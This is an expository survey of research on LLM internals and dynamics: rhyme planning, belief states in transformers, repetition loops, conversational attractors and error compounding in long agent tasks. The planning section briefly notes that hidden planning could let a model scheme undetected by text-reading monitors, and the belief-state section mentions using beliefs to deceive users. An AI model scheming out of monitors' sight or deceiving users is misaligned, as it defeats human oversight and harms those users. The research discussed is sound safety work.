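Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could continue a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, selecting "rabbit" in advance and writing a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same line, so to distinguish them researchers have to look at the activations, the vectors that the network computes on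 the way to its output.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interpretability researchers found parts of the activations that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line of a couplet, before the model had begun the second. Maar and colleagues report that when the researchers suppressed these parts, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The intended rhyme had influenced the middle of the line as well as its end.

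Maar and colleagues then tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. To check whether the middle of the line had also changed, they deleted the first line and the final rhyme word and had the model fill in the missing word. It still tended to choose a word with the new rhyme, which shows that the rhyme affects the whole line. However, the intervention usually worked best on the last word of the first line, where it is much like changing the prompt. A model could pass this test by attending to that word again at every step.

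Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the text before it. One of their tests is a variant of the fruit problem, in which "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

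Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features, meaning interpretable components of the activations, that represented the upcoming noun. Switching these off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many mistakes. To check whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, they repeated the test with all the other features frozen. This made the effect much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate steps.

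On couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning universal. The findings may differ because the teams measured different things, since a line can depend on a rhyming sound even if the model hasn't chosen a particular word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a model's activations can contain information about a coming rhyme that has almost no effect on what the model writes, so finding a future word there isn't enough to show planning. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations at the line break, and the probes predicted the coming rhyme well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of second lines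 switched to the new rhyme, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, because those models kept using the rhyme word itself rather than the information at the line break.

Ma and Rui also tried their probes on ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

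These experiments show that a model that writes one token at a time can look ahead. However, they cover only small tasks, in open models of up to 70 billion parameters and one two-year-old commercial model. Hanna and Ameisen point out that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting monitors that read its text. Planning a rhyme for "grab it" is far simpler than scheming, but the formal model does not rule out the longer plans that scheming would require.

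### Hidden states

Tracking the world means inferring things that no single token shows. The standard mathematical model of this is a hidden Markov process, in which a hidden state changes from step to step as an ordinary Markov chain and a token is emitted at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

Shalizi's source of zeros and ones, in which ones always come in blocks of even length, is a hidden Markov process called the even process. It needs only two hidden states. In the "even" state, it either outputs 0 and stays there or outputs 1 and moves to "odd", with equal probability. In the "odd" state, it always outputs 1 and returns to "even".

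An observer who knows these rules can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Before any token arrives, the probability of "even" is 2/3, because the process spends two thirds of its time there in the long run. Suppose the first token is 1. The process either went from "even" to "odd", with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, or from "odd" to "even", with probability 1/3 · 1 = 1/3. Since these are equally likely, each state now has probability 1/2. Repeating this calculation, which is Bayes' rule, gives the following table.

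| Tokens seen | Probability of "even" | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 111 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1/2 |

A single 0 reveals the hidden state, after which the observer can track it exactly. Until a 0 appears, the observer's belief about the state alternates between the same two values. After k ones in a row, a chain of order k therefore assigns 0 a probability of 1/3 or 1/4, when the correct probability is 1/2 or 0. This is true for every k, so no chain of finite order reproduces the even process exactly, although a two-state machine does.

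This limitation hardly matters for a transformer with a long window, because the window almost always contains a 0. The Markov property does not determine whether a particular network can do the counting, or whether training teaches it to.

### Belief states inside small transformers

Two texts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. A predictor that treated them alike would predict the next token just as well but make mistakes on later ones. To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network provably must retain in its hidden vector everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future. A transformer can look back at the text instead, so Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) treat the corresponding claim about transformers as a hypothesis, which they test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

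Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach in Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's tokens without showing it the hidden states. They used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its final activations, which were vectors of 64 numbers. A two-dimensional projection of these vectors closely reproduced the fractal.

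Regression can find patterns that aren't really there, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which means the architecture alone did not produce it. When the team fitted the regression on 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that stored only those probabilities would produce the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that generates two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-token predictions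 explained only 31%. However, the regression found the beliefs only when it used all the layers together.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that builds up these beliefs. It describes the 2024 work as showing that transformers minimising next-token loss must represent the distribution over the entire future. That overstates the result, which is mainly experimental. Shai and colleagues themselves mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

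### Tests beyond toy data

The 2024 experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tried to get closer to real text. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary prose and, at each token, pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which were arranged in a ring. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents and looked in it for beliefs about which direction was active.

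A linear probe explained 49% of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer that knew the process exactly. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. But the variation explained was still 41% on the same documents for a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the 49% therefore reflects recognising the current direction from recent words, and only the eight-point difference suggests that the model had learned how the hidden state moves.

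Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on full-sized language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models probably had not seen these in training and had to learn them from the context. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. After that, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs.

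Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief at the last ten letters, and the model's prediction shifted towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not move the prediction towards the same target. The representation therefore affects what the model writes, which the 2024 experiments had not tested.

The high percentages partly reflect the fitting of the probes, which also scored surprisingly well on activations from sequences with little or none of the relevant structure. The models' predictions were also less impressive than their activations. Qwen3.5-9B's median accuracy was about that of a Markov chain that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues suggest that some of the information in the activations never reaches the output. They also chose processes that are fairly easy to predict, and they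 could not show whether the parts of a belief that matter only for later tokens influence what the model writes later.

The theory cannot hold exactly for natural language. Shai and colleagues expect a model with minimal loss to need at least as many activation dimensions as the simplest generator of its data has hidden states. Language would need far more dimensions than any network has, so a real model must compress its beliefs, and the theory does not yet specify what information the model discards. The theory also covers only the information that a good predictor retains, not how a model uses it. Two models could have identical beliefs about a user, and one could use them to help the user while the other used them to deceive.

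## Repetition loops and other states a model rarely leaves

Language models sometimes repeat a sentence or a line of data until they reach a length limit. Chain models predict this behaviour better than they predict any other. If a model is repeating one exact sentence, we can calculate its chance of continuing, because only one continuation keeps the loop going. But a pair of models stuck on a theme can stay on it in countless different wordings, and nobody can add up all their probabilities.

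### How long a loop survives

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) study what happens once a context ends in several exact copies of the same span of tokens. The loop continues until a new token differs from the corresponding token in the span.

While a loop survives, we know the whole context in advance, since it is the original text followed by copies of the span. The sampler therefore has a fixed probability of producing the matching token at each step. Let Qₙ be the probability of completing one more copy after n copies, which is the product of these numbers over the span. By the chain rule of probability, a loop with k copies lasts for at least m more with probability

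Qₖ · Qₖ₊₁ · … · Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

If the next three copies have probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the loop continues through all three with probability 0.68. Calculating this requires no sampling, because one forward pass over the repeated text gives the scores at every position, and those scores determine the probability that the loop continues at any temperature and under any truncation rule.

The chance of escape depends on how far the looping token's score lies above the scores of its rivals. If the gaps are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the softmax formula gives

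P(stay) = 1 / (1 + S), where S = Σᵢ exp(−Δᵢ / T)

If the looping token has a single rival whose score is Δ lower, the odds of staying in the loop at temperature T are exp(Δ/T) to 1. Farid points out that this has the same form as the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which describes how often molecules cross an energy barrier. Suppose a loop has only one possible exit, through a token that scores 4 below the looping token. At temperature 1, the model writes about 55 more copies on average before it leaves. At 0.5 it writes about 3,000, and at 0.25 almost nine million.

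### Loops in small models

Farid measured these gaps in the smallest GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. Under greedy decoding, each model entered a loop within 320 tokens on 37 of 40 prompts. The escape probabilities closely followed the Arrhenius law. The barrier inferred from how they changed with temperature was typically within 7% of the smallest measured gap. This test is weaker than it sounds because Farid calculated the probabilities from the same scores, and the law follows from the softmax formula. Sampling from the models gave a more independent check. In all 48 comparisons, the share of sampled runs that stayed in the loop was within seven percentage points of the calculated value.

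The size of the barrier has to be measured, because the formula does not give it. GPT-2's median barrier rose from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 by the sixth and 3.63 by the twentieth, as each copy in the context made the next one more likely.

Farid proves that whether a loop can last forever depends on how the barrier grows. If the barrier rises by a constant amount per cycle, the loop has some chance of lasting forever at any temperature. If it rises like γ times the logarithm of the number of cycles, the loop can last forever only at temperatures below γ. If it levels off, the loop is certain to end eventually. A curve that levels off fitted most loops best, with a median final barrier of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M.

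Those runs were short, however. Chen and Wang repeated spans up to 200 times in eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and in most of them the preference for the looping token kept rising slowly after the first few copies. By the end, the odds in favour of a typical looping token were between about 400 to 1 and more than 60 million to 1, depending on the model. Scores are bounded, so this rise must eventually stop, but by then the model may be so unlikely to leave the loop that it would reach any realistic length limit first.

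When the barrier has levelled off at Δ and there is one exit, half of all runs escape within N cycles if the chance of escape per cycle is about ln 2 / N. Solving for the temperature gives

T½ ≈ Δ / ln(N / ln 2)

For a barrier of 4, this temperature is 0.80 when the text is long enough for 100 cycles and 0.42 when it is long enough for 10,000. GPT-2 showed the same slow decline, from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024. A temperature that traps a model throughout a short answer may therefore let it escape during a long one.

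Larger models escaped repetition loops less easily. Between the Pythia models with 70 million and one billion parameters, the median barrier rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature at which half the loops ended within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The larger models also wrote coherent text over a wider range of temperatures. GPT-2's range was narrow, with 82% of its texts coherent at a temperature of 0.8 but fewer than a quarter at 0.6 or 0.9.

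Farid also gave 18 school arithmetic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons before answering, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It reached the right answer 28% of the time at temperature 0.2, 61% at the developer's recommended 0.6, and 22% at 1.0. With so few problems, the difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. In the failures at 0.2, the model kept repeating the same step in slightly different words, rather than in an exact loop, until it ran out of tokens. The survival formula does not cover this kind of repetition, because the same step can be written in many ways.

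### When truncation removes the exit

Chen and Wang call a position in a loop locked if the sampler produces the looping token there with probability exactly 1. If every position stays locked from some repetition onwards, the loop never ends. Sampling that only adjusts the temperature never locks a position, because softmax gives every other token some probability.

Top-p sampling can lock a loop by discarding every token except the one that continues it. For any p above one half, a position locks exactly when the looping token's probability reaches p (for example, 0.9). Min-p, another common rule, keeps only tokens that are at least some fraction β as probable as the top one. It locks a position when the looping token is more than 1/β times as probable as the next most probable token.

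Lowering the temperature can make locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p sampling with p = 0.9, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock the position. If it applies top-p first, the threshold remains 0.9.

In the experiments where Chen and Wang inserted repeated spans themselves, top-p sampling at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of spans, depending on the model, through at least the last ten repetitions, while pure sampling locked none. They also let two models write freely, asking for structured text such as tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Under the developers' recommended settings, which include truncation, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 texts and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, where no position can lock, they still did so in 53 and 40 texts. Most of these loops would have reached the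 limit even without locking, because a tiny chance of escape makes little difference over only 3,000 tokens.

### Breaking a loop

An escape law suggests ways to control the sampler, and Farid tried three of them on GPT-2. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut the share of looping texts at temperature 0.3 from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop at temperature 0.5, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The third method adjusted the temperature continuously and did no better than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes these results to the methods changing the sampler's randomness while the repeated text remains in the context.

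Chen and Wang got better results with penalties that depend on the context, though they counted only exact loops, not all repetitive text. Such a penalty lowers the score of a token that would continue a repetition. A penalty with a maximum only raises the threshold for locking. With p = 0.9, a maximum of 3 raises it from 0.9 to 0.9945, and in many loops the looping token's probability is higher than that. If the penalty keeps growing faster than that token's advantage in score, the loop must end.

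A widely used penalty called DRY grows with the length of the matching passage, but it starts measuring again at every line break, colon or quotation mark, so it is weak on structured text, where loops are most common. Chen and Wang instead based their penalty on how often the same continuation had already occurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, 150 loops reached the limit under DRY and only one did under the counting penalty. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at its normal level. However, the counting penalty also suppressed repetition that users wanted. On a test of copying text, one model's successes fell from 126 to 76 out of 160.

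The formulas for survival and locking also hold for frontier models, and a developer with access to the scores could apply them today. The measured barriers do not carry over, because they come from smaller models. Farid's largest model had one billion parameters, and the largest that Chen and Wang let generate text freely had 35 billion. The calculation also needs a context known in advance, but an agent's tools can return something new in each cycle. Both papers start from a loop that already exists, and Farid lists as an open problem how to predict from a prompt whether a model will enter one.

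### A theorem about very long contexts

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, offer a more general explanation of repetition. They prove that, under certain conditions, generation in a long context approaches a first-order Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it.

The proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. If those vectors come from a source with unchanging statistics, a law of large numbers applies, and the average approaches a value that depends only on the current token and the source's overall statistics. Xu and Fang extend this result through the layers and show that the mean squared difference between the final vector and a function of the current token alone shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the length of the context. Repetition then corresponds to a state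 or short cycle that attracts the chain.

If this described deployed models, they could not answer a question about a name that appeared once, 10,000 tokens earlier. Under greedy decoding, each token would also have only one possible successor, so no loop could contain the same token followed by two different ones. Real loops in structured text often do, for instance when a quotation mark comes before several different words.

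The theorem does not rule out these behaviours because its assumptions exclude them. Xu and Fang assume an equilibrium at every layer, in which the vectors follow an unchanging distribution with the symmetry of an ellipsoid and the dependence between distant positions fades quickly. A finite vocabulary cannot have that symmetry exactly. The assumption of fading dependence fails in a loop, where a token thousands of positions back still determines the current one, so the theorem stops applying once the model has settled into the behaviour the theorem is meant to explain.

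The theorem also requires the attention scores at each layer to have a standard deviation of at most 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, one token among 10,000 gets half the attention only if its score is nearly ten standard deviations above the mean. So the theorem doesn't cover the sharp attention that a model needs to copy a phrase or look up a name.

Xu and Fang acknowledge that the statistics of real prompts can change, especially between turns of a conversation, and that contexts unlike the training data fall outside the equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about unusual inputs, which matter most for safety.

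### Repeated rewriting

A model can also return to the same text when nothing in its context encourages repetition. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the first sentence from each of 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news articles. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, rephrased each sentence 50 times in a row, seeing only the latest version each time.

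Under greedy decoding, most runs soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Because the model's input does not include earlier rounds, the transition probabilities in such a cycle are the same on every visit, whereas in a token loop each repetition makes another more likely.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences before any repeated. Longer starting sentences usually led to more variety, though the relationship was weak for film scripts. Sentences still recurred when the runs alternated between GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash.

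Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 450 whole paragraphs. Few paragraphs recurred exactly within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did. The state is much larger when it is a whole paragraph, so counting exact repeats can miss a process whose content has settled.

### Themes in conversations between models

Two models in conversation can get stuck repeating the same text or returning to the same theme. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models talked for 25 turns, and most conversations ended with both repeating each other's last message. Researchers more often report a recurring theme. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual language and symbols, a pattern it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In Asterisk's interview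 *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher described this as the default outcome for Opus, though a prompt could steer the models elsewhere.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to small biases that grow with each reply, like the distortions that build up when an image generator repeatedly redraws its own output. If each reply strengthened a tendency by 5%, thirty replies would make it more than four times as strong. The explanation is plausible but does not predict which tendency will come to dominate.

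The theme that comes to dominate differs between models. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes copies of GPT-5.2 that drifted into engineering and drew up successive versions of a "Growth Contract". *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests of Claude models in 200 conversations each. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%).

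In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this more systematically. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against each other, and converted every reply into a vector representing its meaning. Conversations between copies began close together and moved towards regions typical of each model, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

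For one statistic, Ko and Geiping divide the mean squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and they interpret any value above 1 as separation. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the distance already includes the spread of both groups. The value therefore always exceeds 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Half of the eight reported models scored below 2. The mixed debates are more informative because each model has a partner that pulls it away from its usual region. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including comments on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

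These debates were too short to show that a conversation never leaves its region. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Evans (2026) ran groups of models for 200 to 1,000 rounds and found that their messages converged in meaning, though their wording still varied. Thirteen interventions, including changes to the sampler, the prompts and the mix of models, did not reliably restore diversity. Evans suggests that generating text one token at a time may be the cause, but what the models have learned must matter too, since text generated by picking each token uniformly at random would never settle on a theme.

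Some of this evidence, unlike the work on barriers, comes from frontier models. It matters for safety because, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns, harmless habits of single agents might compound into unwanted outcomes in groups. But there is no escape law for themes, and small changes to the set-up can matter more than the model's usual tendency. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, found spiritual language in only 5% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but in 98% when a single copy talked to itself. The single-copy figure fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, though other prompts, such as a menu of topics, could still bring the theme back.

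## Extrapolating failure rates to long tasks and large deployments

The survival formula for repetition loops multiplies the chances of staying in the loop at each step. The same multiplication gives the chance that a model gets through a long task without a mistake, and it is the basis of a well-known argument that language models cannot stay reliable for long. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented the argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model makes a mistake with probability e at every step, its chance of completing n steps correctly is

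(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step fails independently with probability e, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, however small e is. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls below half at step 69 and is about 1 in 23,000 at step 1,000.

This would be partly good for safety, since an agent that cannot finish long tasks cannot carry out a long harmful plan. But the formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake.

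### Unequal and dependent errors

Steps plainly differ in difficulty. After "the United States of", the next token is almost certain, while the token that completes a calculation may well be wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, with a separate error rate for each group:

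P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In one measurement, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could be wrong, and each was wrong 1% of the time, a 1,000-token text would have no errors about 40% of the time.

However, if key tokens are a fixed share of the text, success still declines exponentially, but at a lower rate. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues have only indirect evidence that it does, such as the success of methods that compress a long context into very few tokens. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark.

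The assumption of independence matters less than it seems to. The hazard rate hᵢ is the probability of failing at step i, given no failure before it. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through n steps is always

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − hₙ)

whether or not the errors are independent. As long as no single hazard equals 1, this product goes to zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. A constant hazard of 1% does add up to infinity. So does a hazard of 0.1/i at step i, but the decline is then so slow that success is still 47% after 1,000 steps and 24% after a million. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves at every step, success never falls below 98%. What LeCun's argument really needs, then, is that hazards do not fall quickly as the work goes on.

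Correlated errors can make flawless runs more common, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. Suppose half of all runs have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average rate is 1%, and 57% of 100-step runs are flawless. If every run had a rate of 1%, 37% would be flawless.

### A model with recovery

The least realistic assumption is that mistakes are permanent. A model with a chain of thought can correct an earlier mistake, and a coding agent can run tests to find its mistakes.

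We can represent this with three states. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains a mistake the agent could still repair) or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability a. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability f, and otherwise stays contaminated. Failure is an absorbing state, which means the run cannot recover from it, for example because the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

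Each contamination ends in failure with probability f/(f + r), so the long-run hazard is about a · f/(f + r) when contaminations are rare. The table shows exact results for a run that starts clean, with a = 1% and f = 10%.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Contaminations that end in failure | Long-run hazard per step | Step at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00% | 80 |
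| 10% | 50% | 0.49% | 147 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.20% | 354 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.11% | 631 |

Recovery makes the agent last up to eight times as long, but success still declines exponentially in every row. Success eventually declines this way in any chain with finitely many states and constant transition probabilities, if the chain can reach failure from every other state. LeCun's formula therefore has the right eventual shape for an agent that works under unchanging conditions and has some chance of making an irreparable mistake. But the error rate of a single step can be a very poor predictor of how fast success declines.

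### Success on longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's 2025 results came from 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord argues in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard explains these results fairly well, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of human time.

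If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Under the same assumption, the 99% horizon would be 51 seconds.

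Ord tested this prediction only loosely. The exponential curve fitted some models better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord did not compare the fits formally. METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. If tasks differ in difficulty per minute, combining them makes the success rate fall more slowly with task length than it would under a single constant hazard. A hazard that rises within each task could cancel this effect and leave a curve that looks exponential.

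The exponential shape doesn't imply that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, though Ord takes it as indirect evidence that they are. In the last row of the three-state model, the agent repairs eight mistakes out of nine, and its hazard is still constant after the first few steps.

The comparison with humans is more informative. People in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would succeed 0.4% of the time on twelve-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours), but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may combine people of very different ability, which would also slow the decline.

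METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) still cited that rate in November 2026. That rate would take the horizon from 59 minutes in March 2025 to about eight hours by December 2026. This roughly matches the strongest public models, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If each model's hazard is constant, doubling the horizon halves the hazard, so a limit on task length calculated from one model's error rate can be out of date within a year.

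Newer data fit a constant hazard per minute less well. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in total. With the simpler of their two set-ups, the average success rates were as follows:

| Estimated human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% |

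With a constant hazard, success would have been much lower on the longest tasks than on those of 30 to 120 minutes. The time a task takes a person seems to be a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups of software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

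Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, although eight of the ten models did better than that prediction. They support their conclusion with figures for two of the weaker models. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, so a success rate of 75.8% on short tasks predicts 0.758⁴ ≈ 33% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The actual rate was 22%. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3 predicts 74%, but the actual rate was 85%.

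Their explanation is that one error makes others more likely. These further errors can lower the success rate only on tasks where the first error isn't fatal, because otherwise the task has already failed.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors cause further errors, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word and has to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

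Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, possibly because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the whole history was correct, so length alone reduces accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Since the researchers chose the errors themselves, this is good evidence that errors cause more errors.

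Larger models did better on long tasks. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Repetition loops strengthen in a similar way.

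The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to get the right answer instead of the likely one. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without thinking, but asking those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

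Most leading models in 2026 reason before they answer, so they may be less prone to this effect than the models of 2023. However, the evidence for that comes only from one family of models on an addition task. A model can ignore its earlier output in that task, but an agent that has already edited files or sent messages has to deal with the consequences.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured error rates in tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state, such as rearranging a list by swapping adjacent items. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one.

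This is weaker evidence than the experiment with artificial histories. The paper does not specify which models these figures combine, and a mixture of easy and hard runs could produce the same pattern. Suppose 85% of runs had a constant error rate of 1.5% and the other 15% had a constant rate of 13.6%. The error rate would again be 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one, even though no error affected any other. The difference also adds few errors in total. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was correct, the overall error rate would be 3.3%, close to the 3.1% rate after a correct step, because few steps come after an error.

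Guo and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. Given 5,000 list puzzles, GPT-4o solved 78% of those that took ten swaps, 34% of those that took thirty and fewer than 10% of those that took more than fifty. An error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per swap fitted these results better than a constant one. With the rising rate, the predicted chance of success falls to 50% at about 22 swaps.

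Part of the rise may be because puzzles that took more swaps also had longer lists. An 8,192-token limit may also have cut off some of the longest answers. The decline almost vanished when the models could use a program that solves such puzzles. With that tool, GPT-4o succeeded 82% of the time even beyond fifty swaps. A hazard measured on a model without tools is therefore a poor predictor of failure for an agent that can write and run code.

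Agents often fail to recover even when they have the information to do so. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In the three-state model, these runs stayed in the contaminated state for a long time. We can't estimate how likely recovery is from this study, however, because it left out every run that succeeded.

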